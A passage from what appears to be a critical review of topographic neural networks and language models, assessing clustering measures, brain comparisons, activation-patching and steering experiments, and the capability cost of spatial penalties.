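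A simple check for this would be to shuffle the "verb" and "noun" labels many times, draw a new map each time, and see whether the real labels produce higher t-values and stronger clustering than the shuffled ones.

Rathi and colleagues instead calculated Moran's I separately within each "island" of connected significant units and averaged the results. With the word pairs, TopoLM scored 0.52 and Topoformer-BERT −0.51. The negative score could reflect very small islands rather than opposite preferences between neighbours, because the formula gives −0.5 for any island of three units that all touch one another, whatever their t-values.

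Rathi and colleagues found no evidence of verb-noun clusters in Topoformer-BERT, though it did show clusters for the contrast between whole sentences and invented words. They suggest that its attention layers, which mainly relate words to one another, have little to process when the input is only one or two words long. The comparison with TopoLM is not controlled, because Topoformer-BERT was trained on much less text, has one attention head per layer and processes text in both directions. Two of Topoformer-BERT's creators, Binhuraib and Blauch, also co-wrote the TopoLM paper.

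### Maps of how far back units look

Deb and colleagues mapped a different property in GPT-Neo-125M: how much earlier text influences each unit. Neuroscientists have evidence that different groups of neurons in the language cortex integrate information over different lengths of time. The researchers swapped words at various distances from the current one and measured how much the unit's response changed. They then fitted the curve

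θ(Δ) ≈ c(Δ + 1)⁻ᵃ + (1 − c)e⁻ᵇᐞ

where Δ is the distance in the text and c sets the balance between a power law and an exponential. An exponential falls much faster at long distances. With a = b = 1, a word ten positions back has 9% of the influence of the current word under the power law, but only 0.005% under the exponential.

In Deb and colleagues' topographic models, units with short exponential windows clustered together, as did units with long power-law windows. A third type of cluster contained units that neither curve fit well. Most windows were exponential in the early layers and power-law in the middle layers. Earlier work had already found this progression in ordinary language models, so topography does not cause it.

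Deb and colleagues show the clusters in pictures, report no Moran's I, and say that establishing a more precise correspondence with the human language system needs further work. The maps do show something that contrasts between two topics don't, which is how much of the preceding text a unit uses. If a unit uses only the last few words, for example, it can't be where the model keeps track of a long document's subject.

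### Faces, speech, language and other minds in Topo-Omni

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their multimodal model, Topo-Omni, with a set of videos, sounds and texts that neuroscientists use to locate many brain regions in one session. The model has clusters that respond more to faces than to objects, and others for objects, scenes, bodies and written words. Its audio encoder has clusters for speech and human voices. The encoders also contain smooth maps of positions in the visual field and of sound frequency, but these lack the pinwheels and the overall low-to-high frequency gradient found in the brain.

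The researchers gave the language module written questions and sentences. One network of units responded more to sentences than to invented words, and another more to arithmetic than to stories. A third responded more to questions about someone's mistaken belief than to questions about an outdated photograph. Both require reasoning about a false representation, but only the belief questions involve theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think.

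AlKhamissi and colleagues report selectivity as d′, the difference between mean responses measured in standard deviations. The d′ was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for arithmetic, 0.36 for faces and 0.15 for theory of mind. If a unit with a d′ of 0.36 has normally distributed responses, a random face clip will activate it more than a random clip of something else about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a d′ of 0.15, the figure is 54%. The paper's significance tests overstate the certainty of these differences. The test for faces treats 339 units as independent observations, but training with the spatial loss made neighbouring units respond alike.

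For each visual region and for speech, the researchers also compared the average responses to ten kinds of stimulus with those of the corresponding region in six people.

| Region | Correlation between model and human responses | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.89 | Yes |
| Faces | 0.88 | Yes |
| Speech | 0.69 | Yes |
| Scenes | 0.63 | No |
| Written words | 0.61 | No |
| Bodies | 0.38 | No |

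The paper gives an average of 0.75 for vision, but this omits bodies. Including them lowers it to 0.68.

The non-topographic control reproduced the human response profiles about as well as the topographic model did. It also had selective units in similar numbers and of similar strength, but they were scattered across the sheet. So the original Qwen model had probably already learned to distinguish faces from objects, and the spatial loss grouped the units that do so.

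Topo-Omni was more clustered than the control for all ten kinds of stimulus tested. The researchers used the island version of Moran's I and a filter 4 mm wide, twice the width in the TopoLM study. On a random map, this filter would produce an ordinary Moran's I of about 0.88. The researchers also removed non-significant units before smoothing, so even a single isolated unit became a smooth blob. They processed both models' maps the same way, so the difference between the scores is meaningful, but the absolute scores are not.

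Clustering exceeded the control's by a large margin for images and sounds, but by a much smaller one for language, arithmetic and theory of mind, which matter most for inspecting how a language model reasons. No unit in the theory-of-mind test passed the threshold used elsewhere, so the researchers relaxed it. They attribute the weaker clustering to training on videos, whereas all three tests used text.

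### Brain comparisons that ignore the layout

Several of the comparisons with brain recordings would give the same result if someone shuffled all the units on the sheet.

Binhuraib and colleagues recorded the brain activity of five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences. They searched for pairs of patterns, one across voxels and one across model units, that grew stronger and weaker together from sentence to sentence. They found ten pairs using 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. The first two pairs matched reliably in every part of the attention layer they examined, but later ones usually did not. The match was weaker in brain areas that control movement and with an untrained model, so it probably reflects language. A non-topographic BERT matched the brain about as well. The researchers had expected this because their method does not use the units' positions.

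In the example shown, the third pair was smoothly organised in both the brain and the model, but the two maps did not match. The movement areas also had smooth responses to sentences. So two systems can both be topographic without being organised by the same features.

Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for comparing models with brains, has the same limitation. It uses linear regression to predict brain activity from a model's activations and measures how well the predictions correlate with the recordings. The order of the units makes no difference to such a regression. TopoLM averaged 0.78 over four datasets and its control averaged 0.80, a difference that was not statistically significant. TopoLM did better on two of the datasets and worse on the other two. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found almost no difference between Topo-Omni, its control and the original Qwen model in predicting activity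 in twelve visual regions. Correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 across regions, and the models differed by at most 0.005 in any region.

These scores show that spatial training did little harm to the match between the models' responses and the brain's, but they don't measure whether the layout became more brain-like. Testing that would require comparing the positions of regions, for instance by checking whether areas that are adjacent in the brain are also adjacent in the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that Topo-Omni does not model the precise relative positions of human brain regions.

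### New animal and landscape networks

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used Topo-Omni to look for brain networks that nobody had described. They used fMRI recordings of 83 people watching short videos, and divided the videos into two-second segments. A separate embedding model grouped segments with similar content, and the researchers used Topo-Omni's activations to help decide how finely to split the groups. For each resulting group, they looked for places in the brain that responded more to that group's segments than to all others.

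AlKhamissi and colleagues highlight three groups. One consists of faces in interview-like settings and activated an area near the known face regions, though not exactly where expected. The other two contain animals and natural landscapes, and both activated parts of the prefrontal cortex, mostly on the right. The researchers believe these networks are new.

All 135 animal segments come from a single video, "planetearth", and all 105 landscape segments come from another, "mountainbike". The animal contrast therefore compares one video with the others, so the response could be due to animals, but also to the video's music, pace or narration, or to how exciting people found it. A better test would use many short clips of animals from different sources and compare them with clips of other things from the same sources. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the finding rests on one dataset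 and one analysis, and call for independent stimuli and participants.

The search did not need a topographic model either. To decide whether to split a group, the program uses the median t-value across all units on the sheet, which does not depend on their positions. AlKhamissi and colleagues mention that a non-topographic variant could be used in the same way. If the new networks are confirmed, they will be evidence that multimodal models can help neuroscientists choose experiments, but they will not be evidence that the layout helped.

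### Resembling a brain and explaining a model

A brain-like map can still be hard to interpret. Binhuraib and colleagues present their maps as interpretable, but write that the dimensions of organisation in Topoformer-BERT and the human language network "were not easily interpreted". They also note that the units' responses to different categories overlap heavily, as in non-topographic models, and suggest combining topography with methods that extract single-meaning features, such as sparse autoencoders.

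Resemblance to the brain doesn't guarantee that a map is useful, nor is it required. For example, a cluster of units that respond to passwords or to signs that the model is being tested would be very useful to an auditor, although no brain region corresponds to it.

Most of the maps in these studies show selectivity for categories that the researchers chose in advance, such as verbs and nouns or faces and objects. The researchers computed a t-value for each unit to measure its selectivity. The same procedure works on an ordinary transformer, where one can sort the units by t-value to find the most selective ones. A topographic layout would add more if it revealed categories that nobody had thought to test.

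Binhuraib and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, which needs no categories. It finds the patterns across units that account for most of the variation in a layer's activations, and each pattern can be drawn on the sheet. In a one-layer Topoformer that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the second pattern matched the map of positive and negative reviews in the queries and keys. Someone who did not know the model's task might have guessed it from this pattern and the reviews that activate it, but the model had learned only that one distinction. In Topoformer-BERT, which learned from general text, the main patterns were just as visible but had no obvious meaning.

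A topographic layout can also help someone who has found one relevant unit find others. Moran's I gives a rough idea of how much it helps. At TopoLM's unsmoothed score of 0.48, a unit whose t-value for verbs is 4 above the sheet's average will typically have neighbours about 2 above that average, compared with about 0.4 in the control. The unit's neighbours in TopoLM are therefore good candidates for further verb units, but each still has to be tested.

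## Intervention experiments: whether the clusters cause the model's behaviour

A unit can respond strongly to faces and still have almost no effect on the model's answers. Suppose units A and B both have activation 2 when the input shows a face and 0 otherwise, so they look identical on a selectivity map. If the outgoing weight to the "face" score is 3 for A and 0.01 for B, switching off A lowers the score by 6, while switching off B lowers it by only 0.02.

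An ablation distinguishes A from B, but it can miss a cause. If two units do the same job and the next layer needs only one, switching off either one changes nothing, while switching off both removes the ability. Topographic training makes this more likely because it rewards similarity between neighbours, so researchers have to intervene on whole clusters as well as single units. But removing a whole cluster can hide effects that cancel out. If one unit raises the score by 6 and its neighbour lowers it by 6, removing both leaves the score unchanged.

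### Selectivity and importance in ordinary networks

In image classifiers without a topographic layout, a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments in which Morcos and others switched off units and measured the loss of accuracy. Most units had little effect, and those with a clear preference for one class were about as likely to matter as those without. However, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites work in which removing a single unit barely changed overall accuracy but had a large effect on some classes. Testing a face cluster by switching it off therefore requires measuring accuracy on faces separately from accuracy on everything else.

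Ablation also tests only the trained network, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training loss that discouraged selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks largely didn't need selective units, and some performed better. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that switching off selective units did more damage early in training than later, which suggests that some selective units in a finished network are left over from an earlier phase. A cluster in a topographic model could also be left over in this way.

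### Choosing a fair comparison

Switching off enough units of any kind will damage a model, so the usual control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen units. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of control to separate the effect of removing particular parameters from the effect of removing any parameters.

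The control can change the conclusion of an intervention experiment. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, an ordinary model that accepts images and text. They compared its mistakes in naming pictures with those of 278 people whose language a stroke had impaired. One version added noise only to units that a separate test had linked to the naming task, and another drew on all units in a layer. The share of patients whose errors the model reproduced well differed by only about one percentage point between the two. The selected units therefore gave no visible advantage, although the measure is coarse because Yang and colleagues searched thousands of noise settings for a match to each patient.

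Random units are not a sufficient control for a topographic cluster. Units in a face cluster are more active for faces than random units are, and they are also next to each other. If switching off the cluster does more damage than switching off random units, either difference could be the reason.

### Patching a topographic vision transformer

Ranka and colleagues ran into this problem in a workshop paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They trained a 12-block vision transformer called ViT-S on ImageNet-100, a collection of about 127,000 training photographs in 100 classes. Their penalty on squared weight differences between adjacent units had a strength α of 0, 0.1 or 1, and they trained three models at each strength. They then used activation patching as follows:

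1. Pick a class and find the 16 units, out of 384 on the sheet, that it activates most.
2. Run the model on an image of a different class, but replace the activations of these 16 units with those from an image of the chosen class.
3. Measure how much the model's raw score for a class, called a logit, changes. Ignore whether it rises or falls.
4. Do the same with 16 random units and divide the first change by the second.

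They repeated this for 20 classes in each model, which gave 60 ratios for each penalty strength.

| Measure | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching ratio (class units to random units) | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Average distance between the 16 class units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Average selectivity of single units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Active sparse-autoencoder features | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |

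In the paper's headline result, topographic clusters are 2.79 times as "causally sufficient" as random units. The ratio is already 1.68 without the penalty, so the penalty raises it by 66%. Some advantage over random units is unsurprising, because copying a large activation into a run where the unit was nearly silent usually has more effect than copying a small one.

"Sufficient" is also a strong word for what the experiment measured. A patch that lowers the score for the chosen class counts as much as one that raises it, and Ranka and colleagues do not report how often patching changed the model's answer. In a separate analysis of a single class, patching the class units changed the logit by 0.9 to 1.3 in the models with the strong penalty, compared with 0.34 to 0.40 for random units. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies the odds of that class by about 2.7, so a class with a probability of 1%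 would rise to just under 3%, which would rarely be enough to make it the model's answer.

The ratio can rise because the class units gained influence or because random units lost it. Telling these apart requires the absolute changes in models without the penalty, but the paper gives absolute changes only for α = 1.

### The patched units were hardly neighbours

Ranka and colleagues selected units by activation, so the 16 units did not have to form a cluster. They checked afterwards how far apart the units were on the 16 × 24 sheet. With the strong penalty, the average distance between two of them was 9.95 grid steps, 6.1% less than in the control. The average is 10.62 for random sets of 16 units and 2.14 for a solid 4 × 4 block. The class units were therefore about 8% of the way from a random arrangement to a compact block, which makes "topographic cluster" a misleading name for them.

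The weak penalty provides even better evidence that closeness is not the explanation. At α = 0.1, the patching ratio had already risen to 2.27, completing more than half of its total increase, but the units were only 0.7% closer together than in the control, a difference well within chance (p = 0.66). The patching effect at α = 0.1 was highly significant by the paper's own test, so the distances do not mirror the pattern in the patching results, contrary to what Ranka and colleagues write.

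That test treats the 60 combinations of class and model as independent observations and gives p < 0.0001. But the 20 classes tested in one model share all of that model's weights, so unusually influential units in one model can affect all 20 ratios. Each penalty strength has only three independent training runs. When Ranka and colleagues compared averages per run instead, they found p = 0.082, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They correctly call this second test underpowered. All three runs with the strong penalty had average ratios of at least 2.53, well above the control's overall average of 1.68, so the increase is probably real for this model and dataset, but its size is much less certain than the first p-value suggests.

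The result did not hold in a smaller model. Ranka and colleagues trained a four-block transformer, TinyViT, once at each penalty strength. Its patching ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 at α = 0.1 and 1.12 at α = 1. With the strongest penalty, the weights in the treated layers grew to 3.4 times their size in the control. The researchers calculated that α = 0.38 should put about as much pressure on TinyViT as α = 1 had put on ViT-S, but at that strength the ratio was only 1.11. The two models differ in depth, width and training time, so the failure could have several causes.

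### An experiment that would isolate position

A better experiment would keep activity constant and vary only position. For each class, one could take the 4 × 4 block of units with the highest average activation and match each unit with one elsewhere that is equally active for that class, with no two of the matches adjacent. If patching the block had a larger effect than patching the scattered units, adjacency would matter, whereas if the effects were equal, activity alone would explain the result.

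The same comparison in the control models should show no difference, since positions there are arbitrary. It would also help to record whether patching pushes the model towards the chosen class, and to train more than three models per penalty strength.

This experiment would still not show why the ratio rose. The penalty makes weights more similar, which can simplify a model's activations even without a map. In ViT-S, the number of principal components needed to account for 95% of the variance in activations fell from 167 to 142. Information may therefore have become concentrated in fewer independent patterns. One could test this explanation by training a model with the same number of penalised pairs, but choosing the pairs at random instead of using neighbours on a grid. This penalty would also favour similar weights but would not create a two-dimensional map. If the patching ratio rose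 just as much, the rise would not depend on the grid.

### Single units remained mixed

Ranka and colleagues also asked whether topographic training makes single units easier to interpret. They measured how evenly a unit's activation is spread over the 100 classes:

M = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the unit's activations across classes, and H_max is the entropy of a perfectly even spread. M is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. The average M was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strong penalty, an insignificant difference. A unit that responded equally to 34 classes and not at all to the other 66 would have an M of 0.234. The share of units with an M above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, or from one unit to three on a sheet of 384.

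Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can have a low M even if it has a single clear meaning. A unit that detects stripes, for example, would get a low M because it would respond to many classes of animals and objects. Even so, there is no sign that the penalty separated features that had shared a unit.

The paper presents the combined results as evidence that current measures of single units do not detect a real gain in interpretability. This assumes that a higher patching ratio makes a model more interpretable. A researcher who finds 16 influential units knows which ones to study but still has to work out what each one does, and these units were as mixed as before.

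Ranka and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. With the strong penalty, the average number of active features fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134, and the share of features that were almost never active rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. They take this as tentative evidence of less superposition, but point out that the models with the strong penalty were also slightly less accurate. Across all nine models, accuracy alone accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active features. After correcting for accuracy, two of the three models with the strong penalty had fewer active features than expected and one had more. On average, the three had about 23 fewer than expected, compared with a drop of 140 before the correction. The correction can't fully separate the effect of the strong penalty from that of lower accuracy, because both occur in the same models.

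The reported count of more than 1,100 active features also conflicts with the methods section, which says the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 2,048 features for each input. An appendix reports similarly high counts from a second analysis, which uses a different type of autoencoder with 1,536 features and no fixed limit on how many can be active. The main results probably come from this type as well.

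If so, 83% of the features were active at once in the control and 74% with the strong penalty, so these autoencoders were hardly sparse. In the second analysis, the features had an average M of 0.021 to 0.026, so they were much less selective for classes than the units they were meant to untangle. A change in the number of features is therefore weak evidence about superposition. An autoencoder that actually used only 32 features per input would be a more informative test.

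### Driving and suppressing regions in Topo-Omni

AlKhamissi and colleagues intervened on the visual regions of Topo-Omni and report much larger effects. They borrowed the method from work on steering ordinary language models. For each category c, they calculated a vector

v = average activation for category c − average activation for all other categories

and added λ·v to the activations of selected units. A positive λ drives the region, pushing its units towards their typical response to the category. A negative λ suppresses the region. The selected units were the 10% most selective in the region, except in the driving experiment, where the researchers varied the share from 5% to 30%.

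Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every video. Driving the regions for bodies, scenes and objects had similar but much weaker effects. Suppressing the face units reduced face identification to almost zero but left accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects mostly intact. Suppressing the regions for bodies, scenes or objects had little effect on face identification.

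These results are good evidence that the face units' activations can control the model's answers about faces. This was not obvious from the selectivity map, because the face region preferred faces only weakly (d′ = 0.36). Weak preferences in many units can add up when an intervention shifts all the units in the same direction.

Suppression in these experiments shifts a unit's activation by λv, with λ negative, rather than setting it to zero. Suppose a unit's average activation is 1.0 for faces and 0.6 for everything else, so v is 0.4. With λ = −1, a typical face now produces 0.6, the same as a typical non-face, which removes the information that a face is present. With λ = −5, it produces −1.0, a value that the unit may never have for a real video and that could confuse later layers in other ways. The methods section gives no value for λ, so it is unclear which case applies. The same uncertainty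 applies to driving, where a strong enough push might produce the answer "face" even if real faces never move the units that far.

The evidence that the effects are specific to each region is also incomplete. If the body region is separate from the face region, suppressing it should impair the recognition of bodies but not faces. AlKhamissi and colleagues report only the effect on faces. If suppressing the body region did not impair the recognition of bodies either, the intact recognition of faces would just mean that the intervention was too weak. This is plausible, because driving regions other than the face region had much weaker effects.

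### What the layout contributed

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that face recognition depends on a spatially localised cluster. To show that the localisation matters, they would have to compare the effects of interventions on Topo-Omni and on a model whose equally selective units are scattered. Their non-topographic control is such a model, but they report no interventions on it or on random units in Topo-Omni.

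The intervention does not require the units to be adjacent, so it could also be applied to the control. If face identification collapsed there too, the result would show that face-selective units matter in this family of models whether or not the units form a map. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that similar ablations are possible in non-topographic models. They see the advantage of topography as letting a researcher stimulate or suppress a whole compact region, as neuroscientists do.

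A researcher could test this advantage by suppressing units chosen by position alone. The test would suppress every unit within a certain distance of the most face-selective one, including units with no preference for faces. If face recognition dropped sharply and other abilities did not, the region's location would be a useful guide for intervening on the model. If other abilities also declined, the cluster would be less specialised than it looks on a smoothed map.

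Compact regions are useful in neuroscience because an electrode stimulates all the tissue around it and cannot select scattered cells. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used topographic vision models to plan electrical stimulation of the inferior temporal cortex in monkeys, and reports that the stimulation biased the animals' responses to images of objects. The researchers call the result a proof of principle. The signal from the implants degraded before they could test whether randomly chosen stimulation sites and images would produce the same changes. This reason for wanting compact regions does not apply inside a transformer, where software can reach any set of units equally easily.

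### Automated circuit discovery with BIMT

In January 2024, Nainani trained five digit networks, one with BIMT and four with simpler methods. They are an early test of whether a spatial penalty helps a program find the units that cause a behaviour.

The search program also looked for a circuit for straight lines, using pairs of digits such as 9 and 4. To find the circuit for closed loops, it copied activations one at a time from the run on an 8 into the run on a 3 and measured how far each copy moved the output towards the output for the 8. The units with the largest effect in each layer formed the circuit. Nainani then measured how much the circuit's logits differed from the full network's.

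| Training method | Logit difference, loops | Logit difference, straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 |
| L1 and distances | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 |
| BIMT (L1, distances and swaps) | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 |

BIMT had the lowest value on both tasks, but L1 alone produced most of the improvement over the network without a penalty (86% for loops and 99% for straight lines). The difference between BIMT and L1 is far smaller than the margins of error for straight lines. It is clearer for loops, but could still reflect a lucky training run because there was only one network per method. The practical gain was small. On the digits 3 and 8, the loop circuit from the BIMT network was 97.0% accurate, compared with 96.1% for the L1 network's.

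Part of the large gap between L1 and no penalty may come from the measure. L1 shrinks weights, which tends to make all logits smaller, and smaller logits produce smaller differences even if the circuit is no better. Dividing each difference by the typical size of the network's logits would remove this effect.

Nainani also reports that BIMT made the search faster, but the saving was less than 2%. Finding the loop circuit took 93.8 seconds with BIMT, 94.3 with L1 and 95.4 without a penalty. The search tested every activation regardless of its position. Nainani did not try a search that used the layout, which might save much more time. Such a search could, for example, test a whole region first and examine its units only if the region mattered.

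In all of these experiments, researchers or programs picked units by how they responded or what they did, with little or no use of the layout. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing a visible layout when they removed modules from their modular-addition network, because those modules were already apparent in the wiring diagram.

### No interventions yet on topographic language models

Nobody appears to have published an ablation, patching or steering experiment on the clusters of a topographic language model. The evidence for TopoLM's verb and noun clusters is therefore still correlational. The same is true of Topo-Omni's regions for language, arithmetic and theory of mind, because AlKhamissi and colleagues intervened only on the regions for visual categories.

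Work on ordinary language models shows what such an experiment could look like. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. With half of the pairs, they found the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activations differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested, on the other half, whether the model still gave the correct sentence a higher probability.

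Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, while ablating a random 1% lowered it by 1.68%. The drop ranged widely across models, from 20.91% in a Gemma model to 0.76% in a DeepSeek model, which is less than the average for random units. The effects were not significantly larger for phenomena where the two halves of the data picked out more of the same units. A unit's response to grammatical errors can therefore be highly reproducible without the unit being especially important for the model's judgements.

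Kryvosheieva and colleagues found these units without any layout, so a topographic model would have to offer something more. In TopoLM, one could start with the most verb-selective unit on a sheet and switch off the 7 × 7 square around it, which contains 49 units. One could then compare the damage to the model's predictions of verbs and of other words with the damage from switching off:

- the 49 most verb-selective units anywhere on the sheet
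- 49 scattered units with the same t-values as those in the square
- 49 random units

If disabling the square did nearly as much specific damage as disabling the 49 most selective units, finding one verb unit would be enough to locate a group that matters to the model's behaviour. Comparing the square with the scattered units would show whether adjacency has any effect beyond selectivity. Repeating the experiment on TopoLM's non-topographic control would show how much of the square's effect depends on topographic training.

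If switching off the verb cluster on one sheet caused no detectable damage, verb clusters might still affect the model's behaviour, because the layers behind the other 23 sheets may also add information about verbs. To switch off several clusters at once, a researcher would first have to locate the verb cluster on each sheet separately.

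## Controlled comparisons: what the penalties cost in capability

A spatial penalty usually changes what a model's units compute, and that can make the model worse at its task. The table compares each method with its non-topographic control.

| Method and model | Measure | Control | Topographic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT, two-layer transformer | Squared error on in-context regression (lower is better) | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
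| BIMT, digit network | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Topoformer, one layer | Accuracy on film reviews | 83% | 81% with spatial querying, 75% with reweighting as well |
| Topoformer-BERT | GLUE | 76.9 with one head, 78.1 with several | 75.3 |
| TopoLM | Validation loss (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| TopoLoss with blurring, GPT-Neo and NanoGPT | BLiMP | – | Comparable to the control (GPT-Neo), close to it (NanoGPT) |
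| Squared weight differences, ViT-S | Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% at α = 0.1, 59.6% at α = 1 |
| Topo-Omni | OmniBench | 43.70% fine-tuned without the penalty, 43.35% for the original model | 43.78% |

GLUE is a collection of language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers fine-tune a model on each task before testing it. BLiMP, which needs no fine-tuning, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. It measures how often the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. OmniBench consists of questions that require combining an image, a sound and a text.

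### BIMT on small tasks

Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance from BIMT as modest or absent. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three of their eight tasks (the two crescents, modular addition and permutations). The digit network's error rate rose from 1.5% to 2.0%, which is a third more mistakes.

The regression tasks had larger relative losses. The squared error rose by a factor of 1.3 for the formula with independent parts, about 8 for the one with shared features and about 11 for the one with an intermediate result. For the small transformer, it rose by a factor of 2.5. The absolute errors were still small. In the worst case, the typical error went from about 0.011 to 0.036, on outputs between 0 and 2.8, so the network was still a usable model of the formula.

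These controls had no L1 penalty either, so the figures include the performance lost by making the network sparse. On the regression problem where Liu and colleagues compared five training methods, the BIMT network had a slightly higher test loss than the unpenalised network but a lower loss than the network with L1 alone. The layout therefore didn't add to the performance lost through sparsity on that problem, and may have reduced it.

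### The Topoformer's missing heads

In the one-layer Topoformer, pooling the queries lowered accuracy on film reviews from the control's 83% to 81%. Adding local connections to the outputs lowered it to 75%, which Binhuraib and colleagues call "slightly lower". At 75%, the model made about 50% more mistakes than the control.

The two Topoformers differed in other ways too. The one with both operations had smaller query pools, which normally raised accuracy, so the pools can't explain the drop. The reach of the local connections is an unlikely cause, because varying it had no measurable effect. The remaining possible causes are the large positive starting weights and the training, which was less stable and needed batches twice as large. A model with those starting weights but full connections would help separate these two causes.

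Binhuraib and colleagues trained two controls for the 16-layer Topoformer, one with a single head and one with several. Going from several heads to one lowered the GLUE score by 1.2 points, and adding the spatial operations lowered it by another 1.6. Giving up multiple heads therefore accounts for about 40% of the total gap of 2.8 points. The single-head control is the right one for measuring the effect of topography, but the total gap is more relevant to somebody choosing between the Topoformer and an ordinary multi-head transformer.

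The 1.6-point average drop was uneven across tasks. Nearly half of it came from STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning and the score fell from 82.1 to 75.1. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, the score fell by 3.3 points. Changes on the other tasks ranged from a gain of 0.9 to a loss of 1.4. These include RTE, where a loss couldn't have shown up because both single-head models scored 51.2%, near chance for a choice between two answers.

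Some of these differences may be due to chance. On CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar, the single-head control beat the multi-head one by 3.8 points, although it was worse on every other task.

### TopoLM and "virtually no cost"

Validation loss measures how well a language model predicts text that it has not seen in training. For each token, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and it averages these values. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to interpret:

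control: e^2.966 ≈ 19.4

TopoLM: e^3.075 ≈ 21.7

The control has a perplexity of 19.4, meaning that on average it is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 19.4 equally likely tokens. TopoLM's perplexity is 21.7, which is 11.5% higher, so it typically gives the correct token a probability about 10% lower than the control does. Rathi and colleagues report only one model of each kind, but the gap is probably real, because the validation loss of language models usually varies much less than this between random seeds.

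TopoLM also did worse than the control on BLiMP, choosing the wrong sentence in 29% of pairs compared with 24%. It did worse in every category of the test. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs, so an unlucky choice of test sentences can't explain the difference.

TopoLM scored 3 points higher than the control on GLUE. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial penalty acts as a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting its training examples too closely. This is plausible because they left the penalty on during fine-tuning, and several GLUE tasks have few training examples. But TopoLM therefore differed from the control in both its original training and its fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the control with the penalty, and TopoLM without it, would show which difference helped. If the penalty works as a regulariser, the control should improve too, and an ordinary regulariser might produce the same gain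 without a map.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that TopoLM's resemblance to the brain comes "at virtually no cost to performance or functional brain alignment". That is fair for GLUE and for brain alignment, where the difference was not significant, but too generous for grammar and for next-word prediction, the task on which they trained both models. Perplexity rose by 11.5%, which would matter to a developer who wanted the best possible language model.

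### How the cost grows with the penalty

A single comparison shows how much capability a model loses at one penalty strength. A curve across several strengths would be more useful, because it would show how much organisation is gained for each point of accuracy lost. TopoLM reports that higher weights harmed the model but gives no such curve. The chosen weight of 2.5 was already large. With an unorganised layout, each of the 24 sheets has a spatial loss of about 0.5, so the total penalty at the start of training was around 2.5 × 24 × 0.5 = 30, compared with a task loss of about 11 for a model that guesses among 50,000 tokens.

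Deb and colleagues varied the strength τ of TopoLoss more systematically. They trained four topographic versions of GPT-Neo and three of NanoGPT, with a control for each architecture. They plot BLiMP scores against smoothness, their measure of how quickly the correlation between units falls with distance. They describe the GPT-Neo models as comparable to their control and the NanoGPT models as close to theirs.

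The NanoGPT models are a useful reference for TopoLM because they are similar in size and were trained on the same amount of text from the same collection. TopoLoss therefore seems to reduce language models' capability less than TopoLM's penalty does. It also constrains less of the model, since it doesn't apply to the attention layers or the second MLP matrix.

Results from image models suggest that the drop in accuracy depends on how much of the network the penalty covers. Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to every convolutional layer in the main blocks of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. At τ = 50, accuracy on ImageNet dropped by 25% from the control's. When they applied TopoLoss in only eight places, to match the older topographic network TDANN, accuracy dropped by 3%, compared with 6% for TDANN. The drop was 41% for LLCNN-G, another topographic vision network.

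A 50-layer ResNet with the mild penalty τ = 1 reached about the same accuracy as the 18-layer network without a penalty. Deb and colleagues present this as a success because earlier topographic models had performed worse, but the topographic network still needed a much larger architecture to do the same job.

Ranka and colleagues provide the only transformer comparison in the table with several training runs per penalty strength. Their vision transformer's accuracy was 61.2% without the penalty, 61.4% at α = 0.1 and 59.6% at α = 1. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the weak penalty had no detectable effect on accuracy, while the 1.6-point drop at α = 1 is about three times the largest standard deviation. The weak penalty had already produced more than half of the increase in the patching ratio.

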